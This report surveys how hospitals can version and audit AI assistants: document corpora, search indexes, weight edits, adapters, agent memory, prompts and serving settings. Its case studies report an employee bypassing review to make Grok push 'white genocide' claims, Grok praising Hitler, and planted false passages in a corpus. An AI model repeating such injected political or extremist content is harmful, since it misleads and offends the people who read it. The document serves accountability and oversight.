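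Corrupted text, unlike outdated text, was wrong from the start. The corruption can be accidental, as when software extracts text from a scanned page and loses a decimal point, or deliberate, as when an intruder plants a false passage. Neither kind has to affect many documents to cause wrong answers, since one outdated passage is often enough to overturn a correct answer. A hash can't show that a document was false when it arrived, so the ledger also needs to record who added it and where it came from.

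### Rebuilding the index from the same documents

Engineers can change the answers without editing any documents, for example by splitting them into passages of a different length. If they raise the length from 100 words to 300, every passage gets a new vector and a new score. The kidney warning might then share a passage with the standard dose and reach the model almost every time, or it might fall in the middle of a long passage about blood tests and match fewer questions. If the system still retrieves three passages, the model also receives three times as much text.

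Recutting also affects old logs. "Passage 57" in a record from March may refer to different text in April, so a record should identify a passage by a hash of its text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is a good model for investigators because a badly cut passage can easily be mistaken for a bad search, and the paper traces failures in preparing the documents separately from failures in searching them.

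Replacing the embedding model changes retrieval results more than most additions of documents do. Wang and Tallent ran 100 queries over the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. Any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results and ranked the shared documents quite differently. In their other experiment, adding a quarter more documents left about 80% of the results in place. The two experiments used collections of different sizes, but the gap is wide. Storing the vectors at lower precision shifted them only slightly.

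A new embedding model normally means converting the whole corpus to vectors again, since vectors from two models are not comparable. To postpone this, engineers can train an adapter, a small program that converts the new model's question vectors into the old model's form. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that this recovers 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full rebuild. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing the old index in this way only defers the work. In the meantime, the system depends on the new model for questions, the old model's vectors for documents, and the adapter, so a log with a single field for "embedding model" can't describe it.

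Rebuilding an approximate index can also change results. Comparing a question with millions of vectors is slow, so large systems check only the most promising ones. In a common design called HNSW, each vector links to some of its neighbours, and the search follows those links. *SHINE* (2025) notes that deletions followed by insertions can leave some points unreachable, and that operators commonly rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions. Until they do, no search can return an unreachable passage, even if it is in both the corpus and the index. After the rebuild, the passage can appear in answers again even though nobody has edited it. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) proposes also searching a backup index and merging the results, which would give the hospital a second index to record.

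A hospital could store the documents, vectors, build settings and random seeds, and use them to recreate an old index when it needs one. Building an approximate index involves random choices, but Wang and Tallent found that when they fixed the seeds, five builds from the same vectors gave identical results for every type of index they tried. The hospital should test a rebuild before relying on this method, because a later version of the software might build the index differently. The method also doesn't suit an index that has had months of piecemeal insertions and deletions, because its links depend on the order of those changes. It is safer to keep a copy of such an index.

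The last way is to change how the system uses the index without changing the index itself. Raising the limit from three passages to four would bring the kidney warning back in K2. It could also let in outdated passages, which can do harm even when current ones are retrieved with them. A new reranking model could rank the warning higher or lower. These settings are usually stored outside the corpus, so changing them doesn't change the corpus's hash.

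### How to version a corpus

The basic method is to publish the corpus in immutable releases. Staff prepare changes in a working copy, and software then freezes the result under a new release number. Nobody edits a release after that, and even the correction of a typing error goes into the next one.

Each release comes with a list of its documents and a hash of each. Another hash covers the index, and it is most useful when computed from the document list, the rule for splitting documents, the embedding model's version, the build settings and the seeds. If two releases have the same document hashes but different index hashes, an investigator knows that the change was in how the index was built. For an index that is updated a piece at a time, the hash has to be computed from the index file itself.

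To delete a document, the software needs to add a marker recording when it left the corpus, instead of erasing the text. The live search then excludes the document, but a reconstruction of an earlier release still includes it, unless the law has required the hospital to erase the text.

An investigator also needs two timelines, one for when a rule was in force and one for when the system held it. Suppose a new vancomycin dose, B, replaced dose A on 1 March, but the pharmacists did not enter it until 12 March. The full history has three rows.

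| Dose | In force, according to this entry | When the system held this entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | From 2024, no end date | From 2024 until 12 March |
| A | From 2024 until 1 March | From 12 March |
| B | From 1 March, no end date | From 12 March |

An "as of" query specifies a date on each timeline. It returns the entries for which

v₁ ≤ v < v₂ and s₁ ≤ s < s₂

where v is the date of interest in the world, s is the date of interest in the system, and the other symbols are the start and end dates in the table. If a doctor received dose A on 5 March, the investigator first sets both dates to 5 March and gets A, which is what the assistant had to work with. Setting v to 5 March and s to today gives B, the dose that was really in force. The assistant reproduced its corpus faithfully, and the error came from an update that was 11 days late. With only one date per document, the investigator could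 easily have blamed the model.

NuggetIndex stores the first timeline by recording an interval of validity for each fact. It can also mark a fact as disputed, so that answers can mention the dispute. Tracking versions can improve everyday answers too. VersionRAG links the successive versions of each document and directs questions to the right one. It answered 90% of the questions in its own test correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

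*NeuDiff Agent* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI assistant that helps scientists work out crystal structures from neutron measurements. It searches a local collection of instrument manuals, operating limits and validation guidance. Staff update the collection offline on a controlled schedule and publish it as versioned releases that nobody can alter. During a run, the assistant can search only the selected release, and it logs the release version, the source and its web address, and the time of retrieval. Scientists' own experimental data never enter the collection, which keeps the inputs separate from the system's state.

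Xiao and colleagues ran the assistant five times with each of two language models, using the same prompts, data, tool settings and frozen release of the manuals every time. Differences between runs could therefore come from the models or from chance, but not from an updated manual. The assistant as a whole still isn't repeatable, because one of the models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, is an online service that the laboratory doesn't control. Frozen releases also suit manuals that change slowly. A hospital that has to withdraw a dangerous dose can't wait for next month's release, so it needs a quick procedure for issuing an extra one.

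### When the corpus is PubMed

Releases are of little help when a system searches a source that someone else updates every day. In *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery*, Atri, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, bRAGgen, which answers questions about weight-loss surgery. It first checks a cache of validated evidence. If that evidence is insufficient or the model's confidence is low, it searches PubMed and selected medical websites. Seven specialists from five countries rated its answers to 105 questions. With the best of the five models tested, the answers averaged 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for the same model with relevant context in its prompt but without bRAGgen.

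This design makes old answers hard to reconstruct. PubMed may return different papers for the same search a month later. The decision to search is also partly random, because bRAGgen estimates confidence by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. The same question could therefore trigger a search one time and not the next. Under the definition used here, a paper the system has just found on PubMed is part of the input, but if the software caches it for later questions, it becomes part of the system's state. One patient's question could then change the answer another patient gets.

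To make such an answer traceable, the log would have to include whether a search took place, the exact search terms, the time, and the text returned. An article's PubMed number is not enough, because its entry may later gain a correction or a retraction notice. The operator controls the cache and can version it like any other corpus. Even with all this, finding out which better paper the search had missed would require a copy of PubMed from that day.

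Atri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system before and after a change in guidelines. The ratings are therefore evidence of the answers' quality at one time, but not of whether live retrieval keeps them current.

The alternative is to download a copy and freeze it. *Knowledge bases and software support for variant interpretation in precision oncology* (Borchert, Mock and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes medical databases that software queries live, with the data kept by the maintainer, from those that offer a complete or partial download. A hospital can hash a download and keep it, but the copy starts to go out of date immediately and may miss retractions, as Labenbacher and colleagues suspect the research tools do. For most clinical questions, a frozen copy with frequent releases seems the better compromise, since a delay of a day or a week will seldom matter and the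 hospital can measure it.

### How often developers describe their updates

Published studies give little sign that corpus versioning is routine in health care. *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies published between 2024 and 2026. It checked whether each study reported nine technical components, including the embedding model, how documents were split into passages, how many passages were retrieved and how the knowledge base was updated. The studies reported their prompts most often. Only a few described any periodic or dynamic way of updating the knowledge base, even though 15 of the 28 drew on research literature or clinical guidelines, which go out of date.

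Some of the studies may not report updates because there were none. Only four took place in real clinical settings, and a team that tests a prototype on fixed questions for a few weeks may never update its documents. Such a team could still give the date and version of its collection in one sentence. Without them, another hospital that copies the design and gets worse results can't tell whether its documents are the cause. The teams would often have missed such a problem in their own systems, since 27 of the studies evaluated the system's output but only four measured whether the search had found the right passages.

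## Knowledge added by edits, adapters and memory

A corrected dose can also reach the assistant without passing through the guidelines. Suppose W1 is a model that the hospital runs on its own computers, and the starting dose of vancomycin it learned in training is out of date. Engineers could put the correction in a small store that the software checks at each request, change the model's internal signals while it runs, edit its weights, or attach a small trained module called an adapter. An assistant that keeps notes could also record the correction there. An investigator would have to look for the new dose in five different places, even though a doctor might see the same dose in every case.

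### Corrections kept outside the weights

*MedREK* stores each correction as a key and a value. The key represents a subject and a relation, such as "vancomycin, starting dose", and the value is a short series of vectors that conveys the corrected fact to the model. A small neural network turns each question into a vector and finds the closest key. The software uses that entry only if the question is closer to the key than to a learned reference vector. Otherwise, the model answers without the store. Retraining the network could stop a correction from working even if the list of facts stayed the same.

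Medical facts are hard to tell apart in a store of corrections because many of them have nearly the same wording. An earlier system, RECIPE, retrieved the entry for camostat when asked which drug interacts with clofedanol. In the largest batch of corrections, 51% of RECIPE's keys were very similar to at least one other key.

*MedREK* compares several methods by making 100 changes at once to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. Of the three methods in this table, only MEMIT edits the weights.

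| Method | Changed question | Same question, reworded | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| MEMIT | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |

MEMIT preserved 99.4% of unrelated answers after a single edit, so the damage came from making many edits. The edits were deliberately false so that a model could not score by already knowing the answer. For example, one replaced biotin with thiamine as the treatment for a rare enzyme deficiency. The figures therefore measure control over a model's answers, not improvement in its medical advice. The same team designed both the method and the test.

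Other methods add knowledge by changing activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it processes text. One of them, GRACE, keeps a codebook of activations paired with replacements. When a layer's activations come close enough to a stored entry, the software substitutes the replacement, and the model produces the corrected answer. The original weights stay the same, so hashing W1 would not reveal the change. *MedREK* groups GRACE with retrieval methods, while Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMedEdit*, describe it as injecting parameters. Since the category could mislead, a ledger should name the method and its files.

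### Editing one fact in the weights

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method that edits one of a model's weight matrices. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is a vector that represents a subject, such as vancomycin, and the value is a vector that later layers use to produce a fact about that subject.

Before the edit, a key k returns the value Mk. The engineer wants one particular key, k\*, to return a new value v\*, with as little change as possible for other keys. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the solution as

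M̂ = M + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Mk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and ROME computes it from 100,000 random samples of Wikipedia. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The edit has rank one because it adds a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying M̂ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Mk\* + (v\* − Mk\*), which equals v\*, the output the engineer wanted.

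The same formula shows what happens to every other key. The value for k changes by

s(v\* − Mk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The quantity s is the share of the edit that spills over onto k. It is zero only if the two keys do not overlap, as measured using C. Keys for related antibiotics probably overlap. Using C keeps the spillover small for subjects common in Wikipedia, but this may help less with a hospital's rarer drugs.

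Spillover also makes the order of edits matter. In a toy example, a layer returns a single number, which is 0 for both key A and key B. An engineer wants both to return 10, and the spillover s is 0.5 in each direction. Editing A first raises A to 10 and B to 5. Editing B then adds the missing 5 to B, but also raises A by 2.5, to 12.5.

| How the engineer applies the two edits | Result for A | Result for B |
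|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 12.5 | 10 |
| B, then A | 10 | 12.5 |
| Both calculated from the original weights, then added | 15 | 15 |

A list of injected facts would be identical in all three cases.

### Adapters, and why the name stays the same

An adapter changes a matrix through training on examples. The best-known kind, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves M frozen and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

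M′ = M + BA

If M is a d × n matrix, B is d × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than d or n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, M contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B and A depend on the training examples and on settings such as the number of training steps and the random starting values, so the examples alone do not determine them.

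Engineers can keep the adapter in its own file, or add BA to M once and save the sum, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before. A merged adapter and a rank-one edit both replace the original matrix with one of the same size. The software loads the altered file as it loaded the old one, under the name given in the configuration, which stays the same unless someone changes it.

When an adapter is kept separate from the base model, the base model's name is accurate but doesn't identify the adapter. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters with one shared base model. In a hospital using such a system, the pharmacy and the emergency department could send the same question to the same named model and get answers produced with differently trained adapters.

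### How edits interact in practice

Experiments with real models mostly agree with the toy example. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) made a series of edits with ROME, MEMIT and a third method. The first edit survived much less well when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. *K-Edit* (2025) first changed a fact and then added related facts to support it. Calculating both sets of changes together instead of one after the other lowered scores from 14.5 to 12.6 in one comparison and from 17.0 to 12.7 in another.

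*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the order of edits matters, using fact removal in three small models. In one model, Schessl removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower and then one about the Louvre, and repeated the removals in the opposite order. The order determined whether the model could still identify the Colosseum's location, although neither removal concerned it. The model gave each token of the correct answer a probability of roughly 43% in one order and 0.15% in the other. In all three models, order affected the weights more for the two Paris landmarks than for an unrelated pair. The study covers only six facts and one removal method, so the size of the effect in a large medical model is unknown.

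*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), by contrast, found comparable performance across three shuffles of the order in which a model received facts in different languages. This may be because its method is designed to limit interference. Average performance can also stay the same while individual answers change, as happened when Ning enlarged a search index. A hospital's corrections will often concern closely related facts, such as several doses of one drug, and order seems to matter most for such facts.

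Later edits can also weaken earlier ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made up to 250 edits in sequence. Accuracy fell for every method. With methods that changed the weights directly, the earliest quarter of edits fared considerably worse than the latest quarter.

### Evidence from medical tests

Wen and colleagues tested ways to correct three models that answer questions about medical images, using 2,751 questions that another medical model had got wrong. They compared GRACE, LoRA adapters, WISE (which keeps edits in a side memory), and putting the correction in the prompt.

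Success depended heavily on the model. LoRA corrected about 90% of answers from HuatuoGPT, a medical model, but only 19% from Qwen2-VL on questions about understanding an image. GRACE often worked only for the exact wording of the correction. On Qwen2-VL's harder reasoning questions, it corrected 99.6% of answers to the original questions but 7% of answers to reworded ones. When Wen and colleagues made up to 1,000 corrections in sequence, the results for GRACE, LoRA and WISE rose and fell unpredictably. GRACE's success rate jumped at 750 edits and then collapsed, so a hospital that tested its model at that point would have had little idea how it would behave after the next batch.

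*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) used real changes in medical evidence to test 12 methods of updating models. It collected 6,196 findings from cancer trials about whether one treatment worked better than another. The tests used five models and 283 findings published since 2025, which arrived in 48 weekly batches, much as they might in a hospital.

MEMOIR, a memory-based method, did best on the original questions, raising accuracy by 60 percentage points. Its gain fell to 51 points on reworded questions and 14 when the question named the two treatments in the opposite order. It disappeared on open questions, where the model had to compare the treatments in its own words or recommend one. Further training with adapters and similar methods produced average gains of 49, 36 and 19 points on the first three kinds of question, and about zero on the open ones. None of the 12 methods meaningfully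 improved results on the open questions, which are closest to what a doctor would ask.

Some weight edits made the models worse. AlphaEdit, a method meant to limit interference between edits, lowered accuracy by 9 points on the questions it was supposed to correct. AlphaEdit and MEMIT both sharply lowered scores on open comparisons, by as much as 59 points. Corrections also faded as later batches arrived. In a retention test, MEMOIR gained 48 points on new findings but then lost 32 of them. A ledger could therefore record an edit accurately and still be a poor guide to how the model answered months later.

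The two studies seem to disagree about side effects. Wen and colleagues found that GRACE, LoRA and WISE left almost all unrelated answers intact, but these were not the methods that did most damage in MedKIT. Their unrelated questions also covered general trivia and everyday photographs, whereas Thede and colleagues asked about other treatments in the same group of cancers. A hospital that edits the dose of vancomycin in a model should test the model's answers about other antibiotics, where spillover is more likely.

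A correction may have only part of its intended effect even when the model receives it in plain text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. An AI judge assessed whether each answer recognised the revision and whether it fully incorporated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognised 90.8% and fully incorporated 58.5%.

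Many of the incomplete answers left out a condition or misstated the strength of a recommendation, which may not always matter. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, chosen to include many failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones to be clinically wrong. Proving that a system delivered the right correction therefore doesn't prove that the answer followed it, so an investigator also needs the answer itself.

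### Memory that an agent writes for itself

The notes in an agent's memory can also become wrong when the documents they were derived from change. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a pharmacy record, extracts the name of a drug and writes a summary. The hospital later revokes the record because it belongs to another patient. The record now carries a warning, but the extracted drug name and the summary do not, and the assistant uses them in its next session.

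Chu's October 2026 study compared agents that maintained such notes with agents that reread the current documents for every question. After a document changed, some of the note-keeping agents rebuilt all their notes, and others repaired only the notes that came from that document. The study used two language models, each with about 7 billion weights, and real, anonymised intensive care records. The main test covered 20 patients whose records were not used to develop the method.

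No agent listed a revoked drug in any of 288 medication lists, which included lists for eight additional patients from the development stage. Every method had removed the revoked document and the notes based on it before the next question, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. Chu cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which none of five existing memory systems enforced revocation in every case.

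Replacing a record was harder than revoking one. For 13 patients, Chu doubled the strength of one drug in the pharmacy record. Agents that read the records again gave the new strength for all 13 with both language models, while agents that rebuilt or repaired their notes gave it for only eight or nine. In every failure, the model left the new strength out of the list even though it was in the notes the model received. When Chu deliberately left the old notes unchanged, no agent gave the new strength, and the old one appeared in the lists for eight of the 13.

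The advantage of rereading the records is not firmly established. In a follow-up with 19 patients, the difference was in the same direction, but none of the four main statistical tests reached significance. Agents that reread the records also left out other drugs more often, so they were not significantly better at producing a complete, updated list.

Rereading the records also used fewer tokens when they were short. In the main test, agents that repaired their notes used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as agents that reread. When Chu lengthened the records of six patients to about 10,000 tokens, keeping notes used fewer tokens overall after 2 to 14 questions, partly because the software had cut some of the notes short. Reading only the documents relevant to the task used the fewest tokens at every length. Doing so also makes an answer easier to reconstruct, because an investigator needs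 only the right versions of the documents, not a history of the agent's notes.

If an agent keeps notes, an investigator who checks the pharmacy record after a mistake may find the correct strength and no sign of the old one. The hospital needs a snapshot of the agent's memory from when it answered, which MedLog provides for, and a link from each note to the version of the document it came from.

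### What to record

The right record depends on where the new knowledge is.

| Where the knowledge is | What to record |
|---|---|
| Store of corrections | Hash of the entries, and versions of the network and the reference vector that match questions to them |
| Activation codebook | Hash of the codebook, the layer it acts on, and how close a match must be |
| Edited weights | Hash of the base weights, ordered ledger of edits, and hash of the result |
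| Adapter | Hashes of the base weights and the adapter, whether they are merged, and which requests use it |
| Agent memory | Snapshot at the time of the answer, and the document version behind each note |

Each ledger entry for a weight edit should record the old and new facts, the source of the new fact, who made the edit, the method and its settings, and the hashes of the weights before and after. If an entry's "before" hash differs from the previous entry's "after" hash, an edit went unrecorded.

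Keeping a full copy of the model after every edit would take a lot of space. A rank-one edit is only two vectors, so the hospital can save each pair and rebuild the edited model by adding their outer products to the base weights in the original order. Comparing the final hash with the recorded one shows whether the reconstruction is exact. Small rounding differences are enough to change the hash, so the hospital should also keep at least occasional full copies.

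Without a ledger, an investigator can sometimes recover part of an edit from the weights themselves. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the inserted answer from an edited weight matrix. The predictions were correct at least 88% of the time on familiar kinds of fact, and up to 99% with the oldest models. They also tried to undo the edits without the original weights. Their best method reversed 94% of edits on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, but only about 63% on the more recent Qwen2.5. These tests mostly involved a single edit by a known method. The approach doesn't recover who made an edit, when or why. Restoring a saved copy of the base weights would reverse any edit perfectly.

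### Certificates for edits and forgetting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose a fuller document, a certificate for each edit or deliberate act of forgetting. It has seven parts: the target fact and its evidence, the dates when it applies, the method, the results of tests on the change, tests for damage elsewhere, a way to undo the change, and an audit trail with version numbers and approvals. They also recommend versioning weights, search indexes and memory logs separately.

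A certificate contains everything in a ledger, plus test results and a rollback plan. Zhang and colleagues give illustrative figures for these results, including success on about 90% of edits and preservation of about 95% of neighbouring answers. No method in *MedREK*'s comparison reached 90% success with 100 changes at once. Even 95% preservation could mean that one in 20 neighbouring answers changes, which is a high rate for a dosing assistant.

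However, a certificate can go out of date with the next edit. In Schessl's smallest model, removing two other facts partly restored an erased one. The probability of each token of the erased answer rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, still far below the original 95%. The model would still rarely have given that answer, but a certificate that reported about 0.01% would have been wrong. Each certificate should name the hash of the tested weights and lapse when that hash changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that a cryptographic proof of how a model was trained needs to be updated or formally withdrawn if someone later removes the influence of some data.

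It is especially hard to certify that a model has forgotten something. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), even retraining the model from scratch cannot demonstrate this to an outsider, so developers have to plan in advance how they will provide evidence. A ledger can show that a hospital ran a removal procedure on a given date, but not that the model forgot the information.

### Use in clinics

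None of these medical studies documents a clinic that relies on edited weights, a store of corrections or an agent's repaired memory. *MedREK* and the study by Wen and colleagues report laboratory experiments, and Thede and colleagues state that MedKIT is for developing methods, not for clinical deployment. Chu used public records and does not claim clinical validity. Adapters are probably the closest to everyday use, since *S-LoRA* reports that people had created hundreds of thousands of them by 2023. That count covers every purpose, however, and doesn't show how many hospitals use one.

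## Changes to prompts, settings and serving software

A hospital can get different answers from its model without changing its documents, the model's weights or its saved notes, because the software that runs the model has its own settings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens but only 0.08% at eight tokens, where the software cut off every answer, almost always before the model had reached a result. A limit that is only somewhat too low is harder to notice. At 256 tokens the model still got 51.55% right, and someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that the model was mediocre.

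### Instructions, templates and tool descriptions

Each token depends on all the text before it, so one new sentence in the system prompt can affect every word of an answer.

A chat template is the rule that joins the system prompt, the conversation and any tool descriptions into one string, with markers showing where each part begins. A model learns to work with a particular template in training. If an engineer who runs W1 on the hospital's own computers loads the wrong template, the model may fail to separate P1 from the doctor's question, even though the wording of both is unchanged.

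A tool description explains what a tool does and what inputs it needs, and the model relies on it when deciding whether to call the tool. If someone shortens "looks up the patient's latest kidney function" to "looks up results", the assistant might call the tool less often and recommend the standard dose of vancomycin for a patient who needs less.

While investigating complaints about its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared the exact tokens that its models had received under software versions spanning several months. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the comparison revealed two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which did not affect performance. Comparing the final tokens reveals any change to the prompt, the template or the tool descriptions, including changes that nobody recorded.

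### Sampling, length and reasoning effort

Before picking a token, software turns the model's raw score z for each candidate into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. In an invented example, the next token is a dose, and at a temperature of 1 the only candidates are "15", with a probability of 60%, and "20", with 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. Top_p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, so at a temperature of 1, a top_p of 0.5 would rule out "20".

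Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually improves answers but takes longer and costs more. Raising the effort without raising the length limit could make answers worse. When Verma turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B and kept a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up all 256, and accuracy was 8.4%.

### Filters, caches, routers and hardware

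A stricter safety filter can remove text the model has already written. The result may look to a doctor like a short or evasive answer. A log that records why the output stopped can distinguish the possible causes. OpenAI returns this reason with each response, using "length" when the answer reached the token limit and "content_filter" when a filter removed something.

A prompt cache stores the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt, so the servers don't have to process it again. This saves money, but Verma found that reusing cached text can change what the model generates, although in principle it shouldn't. A router can also affect answers, since the servers it chooses between may have different settings or chips.

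The chip a model runs on can affect its output because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

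Verma changed only the attention backend, the code that computes how strongly each token in a text influences the others, and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Different text can still contain the same answer, but Verma also cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which accuracy on mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines (the programs that run a model), with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Some of the variation came from the engines' default settings and some from rounding. Pape and colleagues also found that, among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

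### Two changes to Grok's prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. The employee had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes, as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

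The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. X users had noticed the problem because the replies were public and obviously out of place. xAI could date the change to within minutes, so it presumably had a record of it, but its statement didn't say how many replies were affected. The deletions also left outsiders with less evidence for estimating the number. This was at least the second such incident. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change when Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

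After the May incident, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction that day. Anyone comparing the published prompts would have blamed that instruction, but it may not have been the cause.

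xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code, upstream of Grok, had added a set of old instructions to what the model received. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. One line told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. Again, xAI gave no count of affected replies.

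xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the full prompt that Grok received on 8 July. A published prompt file doesn't include text that other code adds later. A hospital should therefore save the assembled prompt as well as the files that went into it.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025.

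| Fault | When | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Router sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August, with fixes from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug sometimes excluded the likeliest token | From 25 or 26 August, with rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

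The routing fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too.

The compiler bug shows how hard such faults can be to reproduce. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared because steps of the calculation that used different numerical precision gave different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second bug. Whether the second bug appeared depended on things like how many requests a server processed together and whether debugging tools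 were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a successful replay would not have shown that the original answer was generated correctly.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints apart from the usual ones and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

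Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine load-balancing change began sending many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. It evidently had a record of the change, since it could later identify the date, but it lacked a clear way to match complaints with recent changes. If each complaint had included a record of which server handled the request, Anthropic might have seen the pattern much sooner.

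### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem with the settings and prompts of Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, two of which overlapped for almost two weeks.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
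| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| New limits on answer length in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

Anthropic announced the first change inside the product and later added reminders that users could choose a higher effort, but most users kept the default. The second change was meant to save money. When a user returned after more than an hour, the saved computations were no longer in the cache, so the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once before processing the conversation again. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less of its earlier reasoning.

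The third change added an instruction to the prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, using a broader set of tests, and found that the instruction had lowered performance on one test by 3%.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests each change affected. It says it found the problems through users' feedback and reproducible examples. Many of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments had made the caching bug hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of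 Laurenzo's claims, but the session files were better evidence than a collection of complaints because they recorded Claude's behaviour over time.

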